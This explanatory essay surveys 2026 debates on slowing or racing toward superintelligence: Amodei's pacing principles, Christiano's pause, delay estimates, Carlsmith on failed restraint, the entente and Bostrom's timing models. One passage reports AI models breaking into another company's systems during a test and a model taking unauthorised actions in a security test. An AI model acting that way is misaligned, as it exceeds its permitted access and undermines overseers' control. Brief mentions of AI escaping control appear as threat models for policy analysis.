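3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that the other side complies.

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into an outline for legislation with five principles:

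- *Risk assessment.* Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and they publicly disclose serious incidents.
- *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models as well.
- *Embedded evaluators.* The access that Anthropic granted voluntarily becomes compulsory for every leading company.
- *A speed limit.* Companies wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a significantly more capable model helps to improve future ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer.
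- *Pacing the frontier.* As Lifland describes his position, Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to use a well-defined procedure to block releases, training and internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable. He regards such a federal law as a minimum. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says that states should be free to go further in most areas and that companies that follow the law should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

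Amodei rejects stopping as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that it would deprive people of great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also believes that people can build AI safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. If nobody can see the edge, slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour isn't enough, and the driver has to stop. The comparison is a good one if developers can't tell when they are close to danger. Amodei's evaluators and risk assessments are meant to help them tell, so he and Häggström disagree partly about how well such tools work.

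### Christiano's pause

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, wants something stricter than Amodei does. He argues in *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Patel (2026), that companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, says he wants a pause until both security and alignment are much better.

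He argues for pausing early because pausing later may not work. A company that has just built a dangerously powerful system can decide not to use it, but if its security is weak, somebody may steal the system or the methods behind it. China, for example, could take the technology in the middle of takeoff. The company would then feel unable to slow down even if it saw its own models going wrong. Stopping work on algorithms would avoid some of this risk because there would be fewer methods to steal.

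Christiano's proposal would end the pause only when security has improved, while Amodei's waiting period ends on a fixed date. Anthropic's recent experience suggests that a delay can at least improve security. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining its next model from November to January, moved more people to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

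### How much delay each measure buys

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Besides postponing pretraining by at least six weeks, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. The Straits Times notes that this 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributes the difference to commercial pressure.

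Researchers at the AI Futures Project have estimated how long such measures would delay more powerful AI. Lifland estimated the effect of the postponed training run and the waiting periods, and Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimated the effect of a cap on computing power.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
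| New models wait 14 days before helping with AI research | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, and 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work is |
| New models wait 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months until the same two points |
| At most 15% of computing power goes to making AI more capable | About a year until an intelligence explosion |

All of these estimates are rough. Lifland says the estimates for waiting periods are the middle of a wide range, and that the one for pretraining is probably a little low. The estimates for waiting periods also assume that companies observe those periods throughout takeoff.

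Six weeks shrink to two or three days because Anthropic postponed one activity and carried on with the rest. Its researchers are still running experiments and improving their algorithms, so the model they start training in January should be better than the one they would have started in November. What they mainly lose is some weeks of the new model's help. A simple formula, which is not Lifland's, shows the effect. If research runs at speed v_new with the new model and v_old without it, going without it for w days costs roughly

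lost time = w × (1 − v_old / v_new).

Suppose research would run at 95% of full speed without the new model. Going without it for 42 days would then delay research by 42 × 0.05, or about 2 days. The delay would be the full 42 days only if all research stopped.

A waiting period delays superintelligence more than postponing a single pretraining run does, because it applies to every new model. Its effect also grows during takeoff, when a two-month-old model may be far behind the newest one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Each day of waiting therefore delays it by two days or more, while postponing a single pretraining run by a day delays it by less than two hours. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff, so their results don't independently confirm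 Lifland's. They explain the modest delay much as Lifland does, saying that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

Larsen and Dean conclude more generally that a measure slows AI down only if it reduces something that development needs, such as computing power or labour, or makes developers use it less efficiently. They propose that companies log every job that runs on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. In their example, a company cuts the share of computing power it spends on making AI more capable from 64% to 19%, and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. The company could therefore sell more of its product while slowing development. Sorting the jobs is the weak point, because much research improves both safety and capability. Larsen and Dean would count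 such research toward the cap on capability work, and they admit that the distinction is hard to make.

Amodei wanted a year or two of delay. The cap is the only measure in the table that provides even one year, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals in their current form would fall short of his own goal. Their conclusion may be a little unfair to him, since he allows for longer waits, and his fifth principle could stop a dangerous model for as long as its safety lagged behind. The length of that delay would depend on how strict the government was. Lifland and colleagues suggest that, for AI research, companies might use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. They also suggest going straight to a full temporary pause if catastrophic capabilities seem close.

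Their ideal, though, is to limit the risk itself, for example with a rule that each company may create no more than a 1% existential risk per month. Such a rule would reward a company for choosing a safer method even if it was ten times less efficient. The period matters, because a risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year, which is higher than many people would accept for the whole transition to superintelligence. The rule would also require assessors to measure the risk far more precisely than anyone can now.

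A waiting period also lets evaluators test a model before it starts to influence its successors. Anthropic's promise covers only capabilities research, so its safety researchers could still use a new model during those two weeks. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that the company file a digital fingerprint of each version with an auditor to start the waiting period. The wait would initially be 10 days and might rise to 90, since some problems, such as those that appear when many agents work together, take longer to find. Training could continue during the wait, because annawang argues that pausing it would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

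### How restraint can fail

Carlsmith favours restraint, but much of his March 2026 essay is about how it could fail or do harm. A company that slows down alone uses up its lead. Once the lead is gone, the company falls behind, and the danger comes from whoever is still racing. National regulation could solve this problem among companies in one country, but Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about it, and more so about agreements between countries that don't trust each other.

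Most proposals for such agreements try to control computing power, because it is easy to find. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and large data centres are hard to hide. Algorithms are much harder to control. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months. If the leaders stop completely and a secret project has a fraction f of their computing power, it catches up after

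t = 8 × log₂(1/f) months.

With 10% of the leaders' computing power, this takes a little over two years, and with 1% about four and a half. These estimates are uncertain because the halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, so the project with 10% could take from about one and a half to four years. A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress, since fewer people would be working on it with less computing power, but automated research could speed it up again.

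Carlsmith concludes that limits on computing power could hold for at least a few years, and perhaps somewhat longer, but he doubts they could hold for decades. That would easily cover the year or two that Amodei wants. Plan A's eleven years might be too long, and the generations of research that MIRI has in mind would require governments to control algorithms too. The surveillance this would take frightens Carlsmith, and it might also fail. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after signing a treaty against it, because the treaty had no effective means of verification.

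Countries may have less reason to cheat than this suggests. As in Grace's mixed game, a country that expects its rival to hold back may do best to hold back too. In Carlsmith's example, breaking the agreement would raise the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%. But this deters a country from rushing ahead only if its leaders believe the danger is real.

If an agreement allows development to continue, somebody has to decide which new systems are safe. Within one country, a company can show its secrets to a regulator that keeps them confidential. An international body would have staff from rival countries, and the United States would assume that anything it showed them would soon reach China. Plan A would avoid this problem by having everything published, so that there are no secrets to protect. Carlsmith expects it to be hard to persuade countries to accept this, particularly the country in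 the lead, which would have to give up its advantage in algorithms. Publishing everything would also help any secret project that inspectors had missed.

He worries most that restraint will concentrate power. If countries merged their AI work into one international project, or one country enforced the rules through military dominance, the same people would both control the most powerful AI and decide who else could have it. A regulator needn't control the technology it regulates. The American aviation authority, for example, certifies aircraft without building any. He also warns that a badly run slowdown could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer, and that progress held up during a pause might later arrive all at once.

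Partly for these reasons, Carlsmith would rather have standards that apply at each new level of capability than one long pause that ends when somebody solves alignment. Governments would adjust these standards as they go, for example if unapproved projects start to catch up. He is also wary of requiring proof or near-universal agreement before development can resume, because other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, continue in the meantime. He estimates that risk at roughly 0.1% a year.

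A very long halt could still be worthwhile. If MIRI is right that the risk is about 90%, and a century of research brought it close to zero, the risk would fall by an average of 0.9 percentage points a year. That is nine times Carlsmith's figure for the other dangers. But the halt would have to last the whole century, and Carlsmith doubts that governments could sustain one for even a few decades.

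## Being first in order to make it safe

If governments can't hold AI back for long, somebody will build superintelligence, and it matters who does. Some people therefore want a careful developer, or a group of democracies, to move fast now and get far enough ahead to slow down at the most dangerous stage without rivals taking advantage.

### Spending a lead on safety

The best-known version of this strategy is *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expects superintelligence to give whoever has it a decisive military advantage, and compares this to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292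 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might matter as much as the coalition's lead did.

Aschenbrenner fears that a dictatorship with this advantage would last forever. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could turn against them. Robots built to obey would remove that check, and AI could examine every citizen for signs of dissent. He objects partly because he prefers democratic values. He also says he doesn't know what the right values are, and wants a world that can still find and correct its mistakes.

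Aschenbrenner's argument for winning is also an argument about safety, because he expects superhuman systems to be hard to align. The leader may need to stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or move much of its computing power from capability to alignment. It can do this only if it has enough time to spare to "cash in" parts of its lead, as he puts it. A two-year lead would leave room for such a delay, but a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety", and he thinks the United States would then almost certainly race ahead for fear of China.

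Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". The United States and the Soviet Union could cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. But a country that secretly restarted work on superintelligence might gain an unbeatable advantage within months. He would therefore offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. China would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference, and in return would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology.

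The plan requires security as well as speed. Like Christiano, Aschenbrenner worried that theft could wipe out a lead before anyone had used it, and he wanted American companies to protect their secrets immediately.

### The entente

Amodei proposed a similar strategy, often called the "entente", for a coalition of democracies. Among its critics, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark describes it most fully in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), which quotes Amodei at length. The coalition would secure its own chip supply, scale up quickly and deny its adversaries the chips they need. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off giving up the contest and joining. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently on top.

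Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar argument. Freethink's *How AI is being drafted for a digital cold war* quotes him as saying that the nations and technologists with a lead have a responsibility to shape a more democratic AI while they can.

Amodei still supports parts of the entente. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a June 2026 essay in which he still presented cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies, protected by supply chains and export controls. In November, he wanted the United States to seek agreement with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". But he now wants democracies to slow down instead of scaling quickly, as he once urged.

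The two halves of the entente can be separated in this way because a lead depends on the rival's speed as well as the front-runner's. Keeping chips and secrets from a rival lengthens the lead without making the front-runner faster. Someone who accepts everything Aschenbrenner says about the value of a lead could therefore put all their effort into security and export controls and none into acceleration.

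### Working at the frontier

Other arguments for being near the front have nothing to do with China. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two philosophers who oppose racing, describe one in *Against racing to AGI* (2025): alignment researchers need strong systems to study, which is also why Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense. Capable systems can also do some of the research themselves. If safety research advances mainly when AI does, slowing AI also slows safety research, and the delay achieves little.

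Amodei argues that a company can influence its competitors. He founded Anthropic partly to start what he calls a "race to the top", which means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them. He says it doesn't mean "rushing to build safe AI" before others build unsafe AI. For example, when people join Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

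This strategy differs from Aschenbrenner's and would fail for different reasons. Aschenbrenner's requires the leader to stay far ahead, while Amodei's requires competitors to follow, at least in safety. A race to the top can also work from second or third place, though Amodei thinks it works best for the leading company. He admits this creates a "real tension", because being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A company that wants this influence has a reason to build the most capable model, whether or not it thinks of itself as racing.

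He still insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Roughly, he thinks companies in democracies should compete on safety while their governments keep the lead over China.

### The American government's version

President Trump also thinks winning will help with the risks, but he says little about slowing down afterwards. In September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. According to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted some guardrails but didn't want the United States to lose its lead.

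Later that month, the leaders of six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Three days after the signing, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Amodei, however, credits the White House with steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents, so the rejection wasn't total.

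The aim hadn't changed by early December. When Trump broke ground on an expansion of TSMC's chip factories in Arizona, the White House's *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026) celebrated the project, and the site's list of top priorities began with "Lead the World in SI". (SI is short for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.)

Aschenbrenner considers a lead useful because the leader can stop without falling behind. None of these statements mentions a point at which the United States would stop, or what it would do with the time. A government that treats the lead as the goal will find it hard to give any of it up.

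### Does racing leave less time for safety research?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer the argument about working at the frontier by arguing that racing gives researchers less time with each generation of AI. If racing makes development twice as fast, each generation is the best available for half as long, so researchers have half as long to study it and use its help before a better one replaces it. Racing gives them better systems sooner, but those systems are also replaced sooner. Researchers therefore make less safety progress at every level of capability and are less prepared when they reach the dangerous levels.

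In symbols, if stage i lasts tᵢ months and researchers make rᵢ units of safety progress a month during it, they will have made

S = Σ rᵢ × tᵢ

units by the end. Halving every tᵢ halves S.

Aschenbrenner's strategy, however, shortens only the early stages, when AI is little help with safety research. The leader then spends longer at a later stage, when AI helps much more. To see how much this could matter, suppose researchers make 1 unit of safety progress a month with weaker AI and 10 units with stronger AI.

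| Course | Months with weaker AI | Months with stronger AI | Safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady pace | 12 | 3 | 42 |
| Racing throughout | 6 | 1.5 | 21 |
| Racing, then waiting for all the time saved | 6 | 9 | 96 |
| Racing, then waiting one month because a rival is close | 6 | 2.5 | 31 |

Racing and then waiting can more than double the safety progress of a steady pace without taking longer overall. But the leader has to spend at least 3.6 months with the stronger AI just to match the steady pace, which is over twice as long as it would if it kept racing. If a rival is only a month behind, racing early leads to less safety progress than a steady pace would.

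The sprint may also make it harder for a developer to stop, and in Carlsmith's model a developer that can't stop gains little from testing for danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to pull people and computing power away from safety research, which would then progress more slowly as well as have less time.

Misalignment is also only one of the dangers they list. The others are misuse of an AI that does what its owner wants, a war to stop a rival from getting such an AI, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Dealing with these takes laws, negotiations and institutions. Faster AI may help a little with that work, but parliaments still need time to deliberate.

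### Would the rival race anyway?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate their argument with a simple game between two countries. At first, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. They then lower the value of both countries racing, because that is so dangerous, and the value of racing alone, because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. Racing and holding back are now both worth 3 if the rival holds back, but if the rival races, racing is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. So a country still never does worse by racing, as long as its choice doesn't affect the rival's.

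The case against racing depends on the claim that a country that races convinces its rival that it must race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this is true. Writing in 2025, they didn't think a race to AGI had begun, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and companies were still giving many models away. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race either way.

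Aschenbrenner says Americans should assume that China will make an all-out effort. But his account of how this would happen supports his opponents' case. He expects the Chinese government to take notice as American AI makes dramatic leaps and companies reach valuations of $10 trillion and build trillion-dollar computing clusters. If that is what would bring China into the race, the United States could delay China's entry by advancing more slowly, or at least more quietly.

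The rival's reaction matters even more if it expects to lose. Aschenbrenner describes how superintelligence might find hidden nuclear submarines and disable a country's nuclear forces, to show how complete the leader's advantage would be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the same prospect as a reason for war, because a country that expects to lose its deterrent may attack while it still has one. Aschenbrenner also recognises this, writing that the incentives for a first strike "will be tremendous". If the leader stops for six months to work on alignment, a frightened rival has six more months to attack its data centres. The deal Aschenbrenner proposes is meant to prevent this, but China would have to trust a country about to gain complete dominance over it.

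### A race without a winner

Tegmark thinks the entente fails even if China never attacks. In Grace's terms, he sees AGI as a suicide race rather than an arms race, because he thinks companies are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it. If he is right, the result is the same whether the United States or China wins.

He also challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He doesn't find it believable that a company would keep such a plan from its competitors, because a company that lost the race would be much better off if the winner could control its own system.

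Aschenbrenner and Amodei agree with Tegmark that people could lose control, but they think this can be prevented. Aschenbrenner wants a lead so that there is time to prevent it. The disagreement over racing is therefore largely about how much safety work remains. Tegmark's conclusion holds if alignment would take decades, since no plausible lead is that long. But if one or two years of concentrated work would be enough, a race could have a winner, provided the winner was far enough ahead and used the time for that work.

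The other consideration is how bad it would be to lose. A commenter on Tegmark's essay suggested that the real dispute is whether loss of control is more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule. The commenter guessed that Amodei puts the chance of such rule at 50% to 75% if nobody acts to prevent it. Amodei's own estimate of the chance of an AI disaster is 5% to 25%. Taking large risks to win could be reasonable for someone who believed both estimates, but not for someone who put the chance of permanent authoritarian rule at 5%.

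Tegmark's alternative is to go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, which people can control and use for specific goals, but hold back AGI until its makers can quantify its safety, as jet engine makers already must. He thinks countries would regulate AI in their own interest, as they do medicines and aircraft, so the plan wouldn't have to start with a treaty. But a government wouldn't see such a rule as in its interest if it believed that it could control AGI and that AGI would give it a decisive advantage.

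### Ordinary technology or not

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander argues that people who worry about losing to China must choose between two views of AI. In one, AI is an important but ordinary technology, like electricity, cars or computers. Edison and Ford got rich, but being first didn't let anyone rule the world, and every developed country now has electricity and cars. A country two years behind would have slightly worse AI, much as a country without stealth bombers has slightly worse planes.

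In the other scenario, AI improves itself so quickly that a small lead becomes an enormous one overnight. Being first would then matter, but nobody would have time to find and fix the faults in one version before the next arrived, and the system would almost certainly escape its makers' control. So the race matters little if AI is an ordinary technology, and alignment matters most if it isn't. Alexander objects to people who treat AI as ordinary when discussing safety but as decisive when discussing China.

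That complaint is fair against some politicians, but not against Aschenbrenner. He expects a takeoff between Alexander's two scenarios, fast enough for a lead of months or years to decide a war, but slow enough for a six-month delay to make a difference to safety. The Gulf War example also answers the stealth bomber comparison. The coalition's advantage came from early stealth aircraft, guided bombs and better sensors, which together were decisive even though none was an all-or-nothing invention like the atomic bomb. But Iraq was decades behind, so the example helps only if AI compresses decades of military progress into a few years.

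Alexander also doubts that it would matter much who controlled an aligned superintelligence. He argues that governments put people in camps because they fear revolt, and nobody could revolt against a ruler with that much power. There would also be so much wealth that any ruler who wasn't a sadist could let everyone live well. Even if he is right, Aschenbrenner's worry about error correction remains, because a comfortable world in which one person's mistakes could never be undone might still be much worse than the alternatives.

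### Whether leaders slow down

The strategy depends on the leader slowing down when safety requires it. If the leader won't, its lead only makes the danger arrive sooner. No company or country has yet been in the position Aschenbrenner describes, so the evidence comes from smaller tests.

One of them concerns computing power. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence, a smaller version of what Aschenbrenner wants a leader to do during takeoff. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reports that OpenAI never kept the promise. The company disbanded the team in 2024.

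The record in 2026 is better. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so they had strong reasons to keep going. They also introduced similar tools that monitor a model's activity and can halt it. This may be an example of Amodei's race to the top, or the two companies may just have been reacting to the same kind of scare.

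These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a few weeks. But both came after something had gone wrong, and Aschenbrenner's strategy requires a leader to stop for months before anything does, when its systems are advancing fastest and look most valuable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, called the pauses a good first step but wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify. He also thought the companies had not yet used the extra time for serious preventive controls. Anthropic's later six-week postponement of a training run is stronger evidence that a leader can stop, because no incident prompted it.

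Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. If so, the company has passed a version of the test more than once. But a commercial lead over OpenAI is easier to give up than a military lead over China, and a company might not be free to give up the military lead.

It isn't clear who would make the decision to slow down. In June 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause AI. OpenAI responded to the same concerns by arguing that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. Three months later, the American government asked the companies to police themselves.

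## What waiting costs people alive today

Even if a developer had no rivals, people would die while it waited. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, which a well-aligned superintelligence might be able to cure. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom tries to calculate how much risk people alive today should accept to get those cures in time. His answer is often surprisingly high, though it depends heavily on his assumptions.

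He takes a person-affecting view here, so he leaves out the vast future populations that dominated his argument in *Astronomical Waste*. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether people live in a simulation and whether digital minds have moral status.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks it is misleading to compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, as opponents sometimes do, because people aren't safe without it either. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a bypass operation. Without it, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. The operation could kill the patient on the table, but if it works, it brings many more years in better health. The patient may still want to put it off if a more skilful surgeon will soon be available.

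The analogy fits each person better than it fits humanity. A failed operation kills one patient, who agreed to it, while a failed launch of superintelligence could also kill the patient's children and billions of other people who never agreed to it. And humanity as a whole doesn't have a fatal illness, since each generation has children before it dies.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model offers two choices, which are to launch superintelligence immediately or never to launch it. Without it, he assumes that people have 40 years left on average, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch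 kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%.

The general version allows for life after the launch to be better as well as longer. Launching then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before AGI and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, while q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. The formula works because someone with a constant yearly death rate of m can expect to live another 1/m years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these limits on the risk worth taking:

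| Life expectancy after launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The 97% limit therefore comes almost entirely from the hope of ending ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives without improving them, the limit would be one in three. That is still high, but launching looks good in the model because the alternative is never launching. Developers can also launch later, once safety researchers have reduced the risk.

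### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model lets them do that. A simplified version, which isn't his, shows how it works. It ignores the years people live before the launch, since these are few compared with 1,400, and looks only at a person's chance of reaching the new era. If developers wait T years, that chance is

V(T) = e^(−mT) × (1 − P × e^(−kT)).

The first factor is the chance of living until the launch, where m is the yearly death rate. The second is the chance that the launch goes well, where P is the risk of launching today and k is the rate at which safety work brings the risk down. Setting the derivative of V to zero gives the best moment to launch, which comes when the remaining risk has fallen to

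P × e^(−kT) = m / (m + k).

The wait is therefore

T = (1/k) × ln(P × (m + k) / m).

Developers should keep waiting while another year of safety work raises people's chances of survival more than another year of deaths lowers them. If the risk is already below m / (m + k), they should launch at once.

For someone with 40 years left to live, m is 1/40, or 0.025. Suppose launching today would carry a 50% risk. The last column shows the waits given in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

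| Safety work cuts the risk each year by | Launch when the risk is at or below | Wait, simplified model | Wait, Bostrom's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5% | 3.8 years | 3.9 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.1 years | 9.4 years |
| 1% | 71% | None | None |

In the slowest case, a year's wait would raise the chance of a successful launch from 50% to 50.5%. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, so each person's chance of reaching the new era would fall to about 49%.

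The full formula, from the appendix to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is

T = (1/k) × ln(P × (m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)).

It differs from the simplified one only in subtracting m₁, which makes the waits slightly longer. It also shows a mistake that a reader spotted in Bostrom's table. With a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the best wait is 31.4 years, not the 14.3 years he lists.

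The best wait is longest when safety improves slowly but steadily. If it improves very fast, researchers soon finish most of the work, and if it hardly improves at all, waiting achieves little. The longest wait in Bostrom's basic table is 58 years, for a starting risk of 99% that falls by 0.1% a year. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the best wait is only eight months.

These waits are probably too short even for someone who accepts everything else in the model. A constant death rate of 2.5% gives the right life expectancy but makes too many people die early, since most people with 40 years left are unlikely to die in the next ten. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. With m at 0.8%, the simplified formula gives waits of about 5.5, 19 and 12 years for the three cases in the table. Those waits are too long,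 because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they get older, so the right answers lie in between.

### Impatience, caution and the worst off

Bostrom then adds further considerations, some of which favor waiting longer and others less. Each row of this table includes the changes from the rows above it, and the starting risk is again 50%.

| Model | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 1% a year |
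|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 3.9 years | 9.4 years | No wait |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 3.9 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 3.2 years | 6.7 years | No wait |
| People are averse to risk | 3.6 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting means caring less about benefits the further off they are. In the basic model, it makes people more patient about launching, because most of the 1,400 years are very far off. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years at today's value, and the original 40 are worth 18. A successful launch then offers less than twice what people already have, rather than 35 times as much, and the highest risk worth taking in the now-or-never choice falls from 97% to about 44%.

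If life after the launch would also be much better, discounting can have the opposite effect, because impatient people want the better life to start soon. But Bostrom finds that when safety is improving, the better life can justify only a limited risk. If the risk halves each year and people discount at 3%, nobody should launch at a risk above about 7%, even for an infinitely good future, because waiting would make them more likely to reach it.

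Bostrom accounts for risk aversion by assuming that an extra ten years means more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. He uses a standard formula from economics, with a level of risk aversion typical of studies of how people trade off health and length of life. He points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Someone with the risk aversion in his model would also refuse, but would accept if winning multiplied their remaining life by a little over two and a half. Many people would probably want much better odds before betting their lives.

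Bostrom says such adjustments don't overturn his basic result, and the first column shows that this is true when safety improves quickly. The answer is less settled when safety improves slowly, because the best wait then ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on how people value time and risk.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. In the simplified model, with the risk starting at 50% and falling by 10% a year, someone with ten years left to live should want a launch in about three months, while someone with sixty should want to wait about twelve years. People who are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom concludes that prioritarians, who give extra weight to the interests of the worst off, should usually want superintelligence sooner.

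Bostrom considers an opposing view, which he calls the "full cup". On this view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. The old would then gain little from launching superintelligence, while the young could lose the rest of a normal lifespan. Bostrom rejects this view because extra years seem unattractive mainly when they bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might prevent. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, so even very ill old people valued their time highly.

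### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The models so far assume that safety improves at a constant rate and that developers could launch AGI today. Bostrom then divides the wait into the time until AGI exists and a deliberate pause before developers deploy it widely. He expects a "safety windfall" at the start of the pause, because researchers could study the real system and use its help. Progress would slow later, once they had solved the easiest problems.

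In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and researchers reduce the risk by 10% a year until it arrives. They then reduce it by 70% a year for about four months and by 25% over the following year. After that, the rate falls to 10% a year for five years and finally to 2%. If launching today would carry a 50% risk, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the rate falls to 10%. By then the risk is about 15%. If launching today would carry a 20% risk, the best pause is less than four months.

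If people could also choose when AGI arrives, they would often do best to hurry. In the same scenario with a 20% starting risk, the best plan is to build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Compared with letting AGI arrive on schedule, this brings the launch forward by four years but raises the risk at launch from about 8% to 10%. *Astronomical Waste* implies that avoiding two percentage points of existential risk would justify a delay of more than 20 million years.

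Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It resembles Aschenbrenner's plan to sprint and then stop, although Bostrom would hurry because people are dying, not because of competition with China. The strategy also depends on the windfall, whose size Bostrom assumed. If having AGI didn't help researchers learn faster, reaching it sooner would not particularly help safety.

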